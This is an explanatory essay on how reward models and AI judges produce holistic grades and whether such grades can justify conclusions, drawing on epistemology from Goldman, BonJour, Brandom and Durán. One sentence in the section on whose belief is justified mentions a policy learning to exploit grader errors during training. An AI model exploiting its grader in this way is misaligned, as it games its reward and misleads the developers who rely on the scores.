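# Holistic quality judgements by AI graders and reward models: can they justify a conclusion?

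## What do reward models and AI judges produce when they grade?

Companies that build large language models need to evaluate far more responses than they could ask people to grade, so they use other models to do it. Here, a grader is any system that scores or ranks a model's output. Most graders are either reward models or AI judges. A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences to output one number for how good a response is. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score a response or choose between two.

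Reward models and AI judges often return a holistic grade, a single verdict on overall quality that isn't built up from separately scored criteria. A company may use that grade to change how a model behaves or to announce that one system beats another. Whether the grade can justify such a conclusion involves three questions: whether the grader is reliable, meaning usually right in the conditions where people use it; whether a given person is entitled to rely on it; and whether anybody can give the reasons for its verdicts. These questions can have different answers. For example, a grader might be right nine times in ten even though nobody had ever tested it, and philosophers disagree about whether its users would then be entitled to trust it.

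### Learning from pairs

Most reward models learn from comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, describes an influential version of this method. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The reward model learned only from which response won each pair, because its training loss included nothing about the labeler's reasons.

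To build the reward model itself, engineers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Write r(A) for the number that response A gets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training rule from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. Each contestant has a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, this becomes

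P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0. The gap is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that a labeler would pick A about three times in four.

For each pair in the data, the loss is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), and training adjusts the network to minimize the total. If the labeler picked A, the loss in this example is 0.29. If the labeler picked B, it is 1.39, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. The strength of the adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the loser. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a built-in concentration on hard examples, because pairs that the model already separates widely and correctly soon have little effect on training.

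The 0.75 is a forecast of labelers' choices, not the probability that A is the better answer or a measure of how much better A is. A tiny improvement that every labeler notices would push the figure towards 1, while a large difference that splits labelers by taste could leave it near 0.5. Even where annotators give graded ratings, the most common practice, according to the textbook, is to reduce them to a winner and a loser before training. Labelers' choices are also noisy. In the InstructGPT project, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had not learned from with 69.6% accuracy. A reward model can thus predict a labeler's choices nearly as well as another labeler can, which is a real but modest achievement given how often labelers disagree.

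### Why one score alone means little

Adding 100 to both scores gives A 102.1 and B 101.0. The gap is still 1.1, so the probability and the loss don't change. Subtracting 10 makes both scores negative, again with no effect on either. The training data cannot favour one of these versions over another, so a score of 2.1 on its own doesn't show whether a response is good or bad. OpenAI's team shifted all scores so that responses written by its labelers averaged zero. This gives the sign of a score some meaning, but only relative to an average over many different prompts.

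*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that even adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, because each comparison takes place within one prompt. If an answer to a tax question scores 2.1 and a poem scores 1.0, the training objective does not establish that the tax answer is the better piece of work. This limitation comes from the pairwise loss and does not apply to all reward models. Training a model to reproduce ratings of single responses does fix the constant.

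In practice, the scores contain more information than the loss guarantees. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts with four responses each, which human annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then kept the 30% of responses that a reward model scored highest across the whole pool. For six reward models, the kept sets had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other, separately generated responses to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. The average rating of the kept set fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points.

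Surprisingly, the three models trained on pairs lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, while the three trained on ratings lost only 0.07 to 0.15. The pair-trained models' scores therefore contained information about which prompts had better answers, even though their training objective does not constrain that part of the score. Relying on this information would be rash. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of the data kept 46 to 60% in a sister dataset. Some of that increase may reflect better responses in the second dataset, which came from other sources and other raters, but a user who applied the same cut-off could not have told from the scores whether it did.

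### Asking a language model for a verdict

An AI judge needs a prompt but no special training. In pointwise judging, it receives the user's request and one response, and returns a score. In pairwise judging, it receives the request and two responses, and returns a choice. Much of the wording in current prompts comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Its prompts instruct the model to "act as an impartial judge", and the pointwise version asks for a rating from 1 to 10. The pairwise version lists factors such as relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, asks for A, B or a tie, and instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses. Evaluators don't fully trust the judge to ignore order, so they commonly run each comparison twice with the order swapped.

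The prompt lists the factors but doesn't assign them weights. If one response is more accurate and the other more detailed, the trade-off happens inside the network, and the prompt doesn't show how it is made.

There is more than one way to read a score off a judge. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and ordinary software then prints one of them. At the place where the score belongs, an evaluator can look at all the candidates. Suppose the tokens 7, 8 and 9 have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The likeliest token is 7. The expected score is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.7. (If some probability falls on tokens that are not scores, it first has to be set aside so that the rest adds up to one.)

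*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the likeliest score with the expected score across four judges and found the expected score more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. One reason is that two responses whose likeliest score is 7 tie, even if the remaining probability lies above 7 for one and below 7 for the other. On RewardBench, a standard test set of response pairs, the small model Llama-3.1-8B produced ties in 35% of cases when the researchers read only the likeliest token on a nine-point scale.

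The decimal in 7.7 deserves limited confidence, because the probabilities describe which digit the model is likely to print, and that depends partly on habits about numbers. When Wang, Zhang and Choi let GPT-4o use a 99-point scale, a typical multiple of five received a probability of 0.036 and its immediate neighbours 0.002, though the quality of answers presumably does not cluster at multiples of five. The usual prompt also does not define a 7, so its meaning comes from whatever the judge absorbed from its training text, even though a scale with a top and a bottom looks more absolute than a reward model's score, which has no fixed scale.

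### Two distinctions

Some graders use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted, and check the output against each one. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge returns True or False for each criterion, and the weighted sum of the criteria met becomes the reward. A holistic grader returns an overall verdict without grading each criterion separately.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tests a variant in which the judge receives the entire rubric and returns one overall score. That grade uses a rubric but is still holistic by the definition used here. The prompt lists the criteria, much as the pairwise prompt above lists its factors, but without separate scores nobody can see which criterion an answer failed.

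Graders also differ in whether they write out their reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning graders do, while verdict-only graders output just a score or a choice. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides graders into three types: scalar graders output only a number, semi-scalar graders output a written critique and a number, and generative graders output a critique from which software extracts the number. Only the scalar type is verdict-only. Scalar graders are also consistent, meaning they nearly always return the same number for the same input, but that number can be wrong every time. A generative grader can write a different critique each time, so Liu and colleagues sample up to 32 critiques and add up the scores.

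One sentence in the prompt can change what an AI judge produces. Wang, Zhang and Choi used nearly identical pointwise prompts, one of which asked for a short explanation before the score. Whatever its effect on accuracy, the explanation narrowed GPT-4o's score distribution on RewardBench. Once the model has written an explanation that supports a 7, for example, it gives little probability to other scores. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

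A grader can combine these properties in any way. An ordinary reward model is holistic and gives only a verdict. A model given the 2023 judge prompts is also holistic, but it writes an explanation before its verdict. A judge can also apply a rubric without writing any reasoning. In one method that *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) discusses, the judge gives only the probability that the response meets each criterion. One of the best-documented recent training pipelines uses both a rubric and written reasoning.

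### Where the grades go

That pipeline belongs to the Chinese company DeepSeek. In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) produces responses, a grader scores them, and an update makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Tasks where a program can check the answer, such as much of mathematics and coding, don't need a learned grader. For the rest, developers traditionally used a reward model trained on human comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company has replaced these reward models with rubric-guided training data and a generative grader. The grader is the policy itself, which learns to judge and to answer at the same time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, but warns that companies often document these practices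 only partly. Developers seem to be relying less on bare holistic scores for this one use.

Other work still uses AI judges to compare models. The benchmark AlpacaEval reports a model's win rate, which is how often an AI judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed reference model. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) relies on those win rates as evidence that its training method improves on earlier ones. Grades also decide which data a model learns from. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied this use, and *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a rubric-based grader to choose training examples for software-engineering agents. Finally, a grade can decide whether a piece of work is accepted. The simplest form is best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates several answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Accepting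 answers that score above a fixed cut-off is less safe, because the score then has to be meaningful without comparison to other candidates.

### From a score to a conclusion

Someone might conclude from the two earlier responses' scores of 2.1 and 1.0 that A is a good answer. This inference has several steps, each of which needs an assumption. None of them calls for a stated reason behind the grade, which is part of why the bare number can look sufficient.

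1. From "A scores higher than B" to "a labeler would probably prefer A". This assumes that preferences fit on a single scale, and that the reward model still predicts them for responses like these.
2. From there to "A is the better answer". This assumes that labelers' choices are valid, in other words that they respond to quality and not to something that merely goes with it.
3. From "better than B" to a level of quality that does not depend on B. This assumes a zero point that holds across prompts.
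4. From that level to "good". This assumes a standard for the purpose at hand.

Step 1 assumes that a single scale can represent labelers' preferences, which it may not. If labelers choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts a gap of 1.1 between the scores in each pair. The gap between A and C is then 2.2, which means A must beat C about 90% of the time. If the real figure is 60%, no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that, in general, exact scores exist only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the formula doesn't allow for ties and that it combines safety, helpfulness and everything else into one number. Training produces scores even when no exact ones exist, but they only approximate the labelers'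 preferences, and an individual score doesn't show how poor the approximation is.

The second half of step 1 weakens as the policy changes. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that during training, the policy's text becomes less and less like anything in the reward model's data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which a good statistical fit does not support. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* considers labelers who fall back on a default, such as favouring a familiar format, when they are not paying full attention. Such a default can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but the fitted scores will reverse the order that careful labelers would have given wherever the default outweighs the difference that the labelers did attend to. The problem with steps 3 and 4 is that an answer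 can have a 0.99 probability of beating a very bad alternative and still be useless.

A pointwise AI judge appears to shorten the chain, since a score of 7.7 out of 9 is already a level, but this assumes that the judge uses the scale consistently. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that one judge, Llama-3.1-70B, gave five-point scores that conflicted with its own pairwise choices in 23% of pairs. Part of this is due to rounding, because the count includes pairs with equal scores where the pairwise comparison had a winner. Using a finer scale with expected scores reduced the figure to 15%.

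The conclusion "model B is better than model A" comes instead from averaging many verdicts. For example, in the evaluation that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with those of an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on 350 prompts and in both orders, giving 700 verdicts per model. A win earned 10 points, a tie 5 and a loss 0, and a decisive win or loss counted three times. Suppose that model B averages 7.1 on this scale and model A 6.8. Calling B better assumes that swapping the order cancels any effect of position, and that three is a sensible weight for a decisive win, although that weight is only a convention. Because A and B were not compared directly, it also assumes that the model that does better against GPT-3.5-Turbo is better than the other. Wang, Song and colleagues found that judgements violated this kind of transitivity in 15% of the small sets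 of responses they tested. Most violations involved ties, and a method that broke ties using the judge's probabilities cut the figure to 4%.

Then the prompts have to resemble what people will ask, and the judge's errors must not favour either model. Using more prompts reduces only random error, which with 350 prompts moves a simple win rate by two or three percentage points. If the judge favours long answers and model B writes longer ones, more verdicts make the estimate more precise but leave it biased towards model B.

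## Can a conclusion be justified if nobody can state the reasons?

Suppose every assumption in that kind of chain holds for one comparison. A reward model scores answer A at 2.1 and answer B at 1.0, A is in fact better, and the model judges nine in ten comparisons like this one correctly. Ruth, a developer, sees the scores and comes to believe that A is better, but nobody can say what makes it better. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether beliefs like Ruth's are justified, usually using examples about clairvoyants and poultry workers. They disagree partly about what "justified" means.

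### Being justified and giving a justification

The epistemologist William Alston distinguished being justified in a belief from justifying it. Someone who justifies a belief gives evidence or arguments for it, but people are justified in many beliefs they have never defended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of an emergency in which a person forms many perceptual beliefs almost at once. These beliefs are justified even though nobody ever argues for them. Children also have justified beliefs, though many children would be poor at defending them. An adult who believes that Illinois was Lincoln's home state could probably defend the belief if asked, but is already justified in holding it before anyone asks.

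So Ruth's silence when a colleague asks "why A?" does not show that her belief is unjustified. But the examples give little support for thinking it is justified, because the person in the emergency can rely on everything she sees and hears, while Ruth has only two numbers.

Internalists and externalists disagree about whether she needs more. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be internal to the believer, usually in the sense that she could become aware of it by reflection or that it is one of her mental states. Externalists hold that justification can also depend on facts she has no access to, such as how often the method that produced the belief gives correct results.

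Having good reasons also differs from believing something because of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* imagines that the football coach Mike Ditka has excellent reasons to expect the Chicago Bears to win the Super Bowl, but expects it out of wishful thinking. His reasons support the conclusion, and yet his believing it is not justified, because it does not rest on them. The same thing can happen with graders. A team may have thorough test results on file and still trust a grader because a famous company released it. That team would have trusted the grader just as much if the results had been bad. (Whether a grader's written rationale had any part in producing its verdict is a similar question about a machine.)

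### Goldman's reliabilism

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) set out the most influential externalist theory of justification. Goldman wanted to explain when a belief is justified without relying on words such as "reason", "evidence" or "justified", which themselves need explaining. He deliberately left open whether someone with a justified belief can state a justification for it, or even has one.

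Goldman's argument starts from principles that fail. One such principle counts a belief as justified whenever holding it guarantees that it is true. Suppose a man called Humperdink studies logic with a charlatan, who teaches him that any "or" statement with at least forty alternatives is very probably true. Humperdink meets such a statement and believes it for that reason. One of the alternatives is "I exist", which must be true if he believes anything, but he hasn't noticed it. His belief is guaranteed to be true, yet it is plainly unjustified. Goldman concluded that the principle fails because it ignores what causes the belief.

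On Goldman's own theory, a justified belief has to come from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Careful looking, distinct memory and valid deduction qualify, while guessing, wishful thinking and hasty generalization don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains that the theory has a separate rule for beliefs derived from other beliefs. The starting beliefs must be justified, and the process must be conditionally reliable, which means it usually produces true beliefs when it starts from true ones.

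Ruth seems to infer her belief. She reads that A scored higher, assumes that higher-scoring answers are usually better, and concludes that A is better. Her assumption is true, but nothing so far has justified it, so even on Goldman's theory a reliable reward model might not be enough. A reliabilist could reply that Ruth makes no such assumption and has just fallen into the habit of believing whatever the display ranks first, a habit that is right nine times in ten. On that description, her belief is justified and she needs no evidence about the grader. This is awkward for the theory, because whether her belief is justified then depends heavily on how we describe her thinking, and it is easier to justify if she thinks less.

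Goldman added that a belief loses its justification if the believer had another reliable process available and using it as well would have led her to drop the belief. For example, if Ruth has a report on her desk showing that this reward model favours long answers, and A is three times as long as B, she is not justified even if she never opens the report, because reading it would have made her suspend judgement. Information that removes a justification like this is called a defeater.

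### Norman, Truetemp and the untested grader

Laurence BonJour, an internalist, objected in 1980 with the case of Norman. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has the power. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour argued that Norman is still irrational to believe this, because from his own point of view nothing supports it.

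Someone who uses an untested reward model is in almost the same position as Norman. Unlike him, Ruth knows that engineers built the model to predict people's preferences and that such models do moderately well in general. But if she has no evidence of how well this model judges this sort of answer, its accuracy is luck from her point of view, just as Norman's is from his.

Externalists have several replies. D. M. Armstrong had earlier distinguished what makes something the case from how one finds out. His example was that a correct definition of an albino may be useless for spotting one. Similarly, reliability might justify Norman's belief even though he cannot detect that reliability. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, José Zalabardo argues that BonJour's case against externalism depends on a "highly questionable conception of epistemic rationality and responsibility". Goldman,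 as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, conceded in 1993 that Norman's belief is unjustified. He proposed that we judge beliefs against a list of methods that are reliable in the actual world, and clairvoyance isn't on that list.

For graders, Goldman's revised view has much the same implication as BonJour's objection. A newly trained reward model isn't on anyone's list of dependable methods, and the obvious way to add it is to test it. Armstrong's point may well be correct, but it helps an outside observer who already knows that the model is reliable, whereas Ruth has to decide whether to use it without knowing that.

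In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), Keith Lehrer imagines a surgeon who secretly implants a tiny device in the head of a Mr Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it, which he accepts without wondering where they come from. Lehrer held that when Truetemp thinks it is 104 degrees, he has correct information but does not know it is 104 degrees. Some reliabilists reply that the device is not part of Truetemp's own abilities, and others accept that he does know. People's reactions to the story are poor evidence either way. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg found in 2008 that readers were more willing to say Truetemp knows the temperature if they had just considered a clear case of ignorance, and less willing if they had just considered a clear case of knowledge.

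The disagreement between internalists and externalists largely goes away if Truetemp gets some evidence. If he compares fifty of his thoughts about the temperature with a thermometer and they match, he still has no idea how he does it, but he now has the kind of reason the internalist requires. The externalist could already point to a reliable process. Testing a reward model gives Ruth the same kind of evidence.

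The reverse case is what philosophers call the new evil demon problem. It concerns people who have exactly our experiences but are deceived about everything by a demon or a computer simulation. Nearly all their beliefs are false, but those beliefs seem as reasonable as ours. Ruth's version would be a grader whose spotless record is worthless because the test comparisons had leaked into its training data, and nobody could have known. An internalist will say that Ruth was justified in trusting the grader even though it was unreliable, and a simple reliabilist will say that she wasn't. Both can agree that she is not to blame and that she should withdraw her conclusion when the leak comes to light.

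### What chicken sexers actually do

Philosophers often use chicken sexers as a more realistic example. Chicken sexers sort newly hatched chicks so that egg producers can keep the females. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, they sort very accurately but report that they cannot state their criteria. Externalists take this as a case of justified belief without accessible reasons. Internalists either deny that the sexers have knowledge or argue that something in their experience indicates the chick's sex, even though they haven't managed to put it into words.

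Evidence from real chick sexers favours this last suggestion. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar worked with a veteran sexer to identify a small structure in the chick's vent that is usually convex in males and flat or concave in females. They showed beginners 18 photographs, some of rare and difficult configurations, and the beginners did slightly better than chance. After brief instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, the beginners did about as well as a sample of professionals on the same photographs. Their mistakes also became more like the professionals', with the correlation between the two groups' error rates on individual photographs rising from 0.21 to 0.82. Photographs leave out much of the job, since a working sexer has to expose the structure and decide within seconds. But because researchers could largely convey the skill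 in a few sentences, it is a bad example of a skill without statable reasons, even if many sexers never had to state them.

A hatchery can also check a chick sexer's record without relying on other sexers' opinions, because within weeks anyone can see whether a chick is a hen or a rooster. No later fact settles whether an essay was good. For tasks such as coding, running tests can provide a similar check on graders. But holistic grades are most useful where no such check exists, and there a grader's record consists of comparisons with people's judgements.

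### Reliable reporters that know nothing

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom raise a different objection to reliabilism. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argued that a report such as "this is green" expresses knowledge only if it is a reliable sign of something green and the speaker knows that it is reliable. He held that crediting someone with knowledge places them in "the logical space of reasons", where people can be asked to justify what they say.

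Brandom developed the point in *Articulating Reasons* (2000). A parrot can be trained to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red. It is then a reliable reporter, much like a thermometer or a piece of iron that rusts whenever it gets wet. But it doesn't know that anything is red, because it doesn't understand what follows from the claim, for instance that the thing is coloured and isn't green, or what would count against it. BonJour granted that Norman has a belief and denied that it is justified, whereas Brandom denies that the parrot has a belief at all.

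Brandom accepts Goldman's insight that reliability can sometimes give a person knowledge without reasons, but he denies that this could be the normal case. A community could not consist entirely of reliable reporters who never gave reasons, because its members would be making noises rather than claims. Brandom also points out that when we call somebody reliable, we endorse an inference from "she reports it" to "it is so". The person relying on the report makes that inference, but the reporter need not make it or be able to. So we can use a parrot as a detector of red things without crediting it with knowledge.

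An ordinary reward model is clearly a parrot in this sense. It outputs a score, such as 2.1, and does nothing further with it. An AI judge is harder to classify. It usually gives a sensible answer when asked what follows from "A is more accurate than B", and it can defend or withdraw its verdict when someone raises an objection. Current language models therefore do well on the test that excludes the parrot, at least in their behaviour. Someone who denies that they make claims needs a further argument, for example that a speaker must be able to take responsibility for what it says.

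### Whose belief is justified?

These considerations suggest an argument that a conclusion can be justified without anyone being able to explain the grade:

1. A reward model has no beliefs, so it has none to justify.
2. The belief that A is better belongs to the person who reads the score.
3. That person can have evidence that higher scores usually go with better answers.
4. Such evidence is a good reason to believe that A is better.
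5. So that person's belief can be justified even if nobody can say what makes A better.

The first premise is plausible for reward models and disputable for AI judges, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If a judge does have beliefs, Ruth is relying on a testifier rather than an instrument. Her own belief still needs justification, but the amount of evidence she needs changes. Some philosophers hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason for doubt, because a speaker vouches for what they say. Hardly anyone would trust an untested thermometer that way. An AI judge writes in sentences, so it is tempting to trust it as we would a testifier. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that language models reliably pass on information whose basis other people have already established, but lack reflective justification for it themselves.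 That description suits a looked-up fact better than a grade, because when a judge marks an essay that nobody has read, no one has established the verdict beforehand.

The second premise fits Ruth but not the use of grades in training, where no person reads the individual scores. The only human belief involved is the developers' belief that training on these scores will improve the policy. A record of nine correct comparisons in ten supports that belief less directly than it supports Ruth's, because the result of training depends on the combined effect of the grades, including any errors the policy learns to exploit.

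The third premise depends on a record that someone has to build by comparing the grader's verdicts with correct ones, and for holistic quality the "correct" ones come from people. If those people only ranked answers, as the InstructGPT labelers did, Ruth's evidence rests on verdicts given without reasons. This is a version of the regress problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* presents it as a dilemma in which a reason justifies nothing unless it is itself justified, yet the demand for further reasons seems never to stop. People do stop somewhere, usually at perception or at experts' considered judgement, and how far unexplained expert judgement deserves that role is partly an empirical question. The premise can still be true, but if an internalist accepts the argument because Ruth has a reason, that reason depends on labelers who may have none they can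 state.

The fourth premise holds up well, provided that one is clear about what the evidence supports. A person who dips litmus paper into a liquid and sees it turn red has a good reason to think the liquid is acidic, even if she knows no chemistry and has only ever seen the paper work. Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* quotes BonJour as writing that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion". A track record meets that requirement because Ruth can cite it when asked.

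However, the record is a reason about the grader, not about the two answers. It gives equal support to the nine judgements the grader gets right and the one it gets wrong. Ruth can't learn from it how to improve B, or whether A would still be better for a reader who wants something shorter. And if she checks both answers against the sources and learns in detail why A is better, the record adds little.

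So the conclusion that A is better can be justified even if nobody can say what makes it better, but only if someone can say why the grader should be believed about answers like A and B. If nobody can, the user is back in Norman's position.

### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) developed a similar view for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. A climate simulation carries out far more steps than any person could check, and philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results. Their central principle, adapted from Goldman's, is that a belief is justified if a person holds it because of the results of a reliable simulation.

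On Goldman's theory, a believer needs no justification for thinking that her method is reliable. Durán and Formanek agree that a user need not follow the steps of the computation, but they require a researcher who calls a method reliable to "adduce reasons for it". They name four sources of such reasons. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its output matches measurements. They can also test whether quite different models give the same result, or look at how well similar methods have worked before. Finally, they can turn to experts, though Durán and Formanek consider experts a weak source on their own. Each source must itself be shown to be reliable, which produces a chain of justifications. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

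*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning and sorts the evidence, which it calls reliability indicators, into three groups. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and tolerance of unfamiliar data. The second is how well the system incorporates established knowledge of its subject. The third is social, and includes replication by others and open dispute about the results. For a reward model, the corresponding questions would be how well it predicts comparisons outside its training data, whether experts in the field would recognize the idea of a good answer behind that data, and whether anybody outside the company has been able to test the model.

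Durán's main example shows why accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its area under the curve was 0.954, which Durán reads as about 95% correct classification, though strictly it is the chance that the network ranks a random photograph from the criminal group above a random one from the other group. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result was not just due to overfitting. Durán argues that the network's output does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because the system has no connection to what is known about crime.

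The verdict is surely right, but the explanation does not fit the theory well. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. If the network did that, the missing criminology would weaken the evidence for its reliability but would not in itself prevent justification. A reliabilist can give a simpler explanation without adding anything to the theory. About 39% of the photographs showed people who were wanted or convicted, but suppose that someone applies the network to 10,000 people of whom only 100 are criminals, and that it correctly classifies 95% of each group. It flags 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the other 9,900 people. Only 95 of the 590 flagged people, or 16%, are criminals. A person who believes the flags will be wrong about five times in six, so the method is not reliable for forming that belief.

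Another of Durán's cases has no such arithmetic solution. A network that predicted the risk from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate, apparently because they received different care. Physicians had assumed a common standard of care, and a doctor who used the correct prediction to decide who could safely go home would have reached a dangerous conclusion. Similarly, a reward model may predict labelers' choices very well and still mislead someone who treats its scores as a measure of accuracy.

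### Which cases does the grader have to be right about?

The face classifier was reliable on one set of cases and unreliable on another. This is an example of the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised as an objection to reliabilism. The process behind any single belief can be described in many ways. Ruth relied on a reward model, but she also relied on this particular reward model, on its scores for legal answers, and on its scores for long legal memos about tenancy. Each description picks out a different class of cases, and the success rate can differ from class to class. The narrowest class contains only the comparison in front of her, so its success rate is either 100% or zero, which she couldn't use. According to reliabilism, Ruth's belief is justified if the process is reliable, but that claim is not definite until someone specifies which class counts.

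To see how much this can matter, suppose that testers run a grader on 1,000 comparisons.

| Type of comparison | Number | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Coding questions | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Legal memos | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The grader is right nine times in ten, and a user with two legal memos would do better to toss a coin. (With only 50 memos, the 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a coin might also do slightly worse.)

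Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes the same difficulty in medicine without using the philosophers' name for it. A doctor and a diagnostic system can be compared across the whole population, in the local community, within a protected group or among patients with a particular disease. The doctor may be more reliable in some of these comparisons and the system in others, and Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one level to the rest. A doctor who disagrees with the system therefore can't use computational reliabilism to decide whose judgement to follow, unless one of the two is clearly more reliable.

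Which track record a grader needs depends partly on the conclusion someone wants to draw. To conclude that one memo is better than another, a user needs the grader's record on memos. To conclude that Model X will serve customers better, the user needs the grader's record on the mix of requests customers send, few of which may be memos. A sensible user will also narrow the class of cases by any feature known to affect the error rate, and stop when too few test cases remain to show anything. This working rule doesn't solve the philosophical problem. If the grader does well on short answers and badly on legal ones, and nobody has tested short legal answers, there may be no good estimate of how well it grades them.

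The class is also limited to a particular place and time. Durán notes that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, matched local clinicians' best diagnosis in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark, despite its success in the United States. Developers also replace their graders, and a track record applies only to the version that produced it. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score for updates, which is the percentage of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. If two versions each get 90 of 100 comparisons right but err on entirely different ones, the new version is right on 80 of the 90 that the old version got right, and the compatibility score is 89%. A user who had learned when to distrust the old version would then expect mistakes in the wrong cases.

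Even an ideal track record does not establish that a particular judgement is correct. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make this point about the measured performance of people working with AI. Measuring that performance requires known correct answers, which are not available when a decision is made. If they were, nobody would need the prediction. They therefore treat past success as one indicator among several that a process is reliable, not as a test of its latest output.

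### Should the verdict replace one's own reasons?

Suppose Ruth has read both answers herself and prefers B. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses what someone in her position should do when an AI system has a better record than she does. One view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that the system's verdict should replace her own reasons altogether. The other is that she should add the verdict to her own reasons as one more piece of evidence, though perhaps a strong one.

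The case for replacement is the track-record argument, which comes from Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski's work on human authority. If the authority is right more often than you are, you lower your chance of being right every time you follow your own view over the authority's. Suppose the grader is right in 90% of comparisons and Ruth in 70%, and their errors are independent. Ruth is right 90% of the time if she always follows the grader, but only 80% of the time if she sides with herself in half of their disagreements.

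On the same numbers, replacing Ruth's judgement with the grader's loses useful information. She and the grader agree in 66% of cases, and are then right about 95% of the time. When they disagree, the grader is right only 79% of the time. She should still go with the grader, but she can use her own opinion to judge how confident to be and which cases to check again. Sometimes her evidence should also change her choice. If the grader prefers answer A but its code crashes when she runs it, and evidence of that kind is right 99 times in 100, the odds are 99 to 1 for B on her evidence and 9 to 1 for A on the grader's, which combine to 11 to 1 for B. Using both sources of evidence is therefore better than relying on the grader alone, as long as the person gives each its proper weight. The track-record argument is strongest against people who can't do that and who overrule the grader on a hunch,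 though how common they are is a question for psychology.

Lange also opposes replacement, but for other reasons. A system with an impressive record can look infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It shows no hesitation or self-doubt that would warn them of a mistake. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict is left with no understanding of the case. Hila has the same worry on a larger scale, that people who can get reliable answers lose the incentive to understand them.

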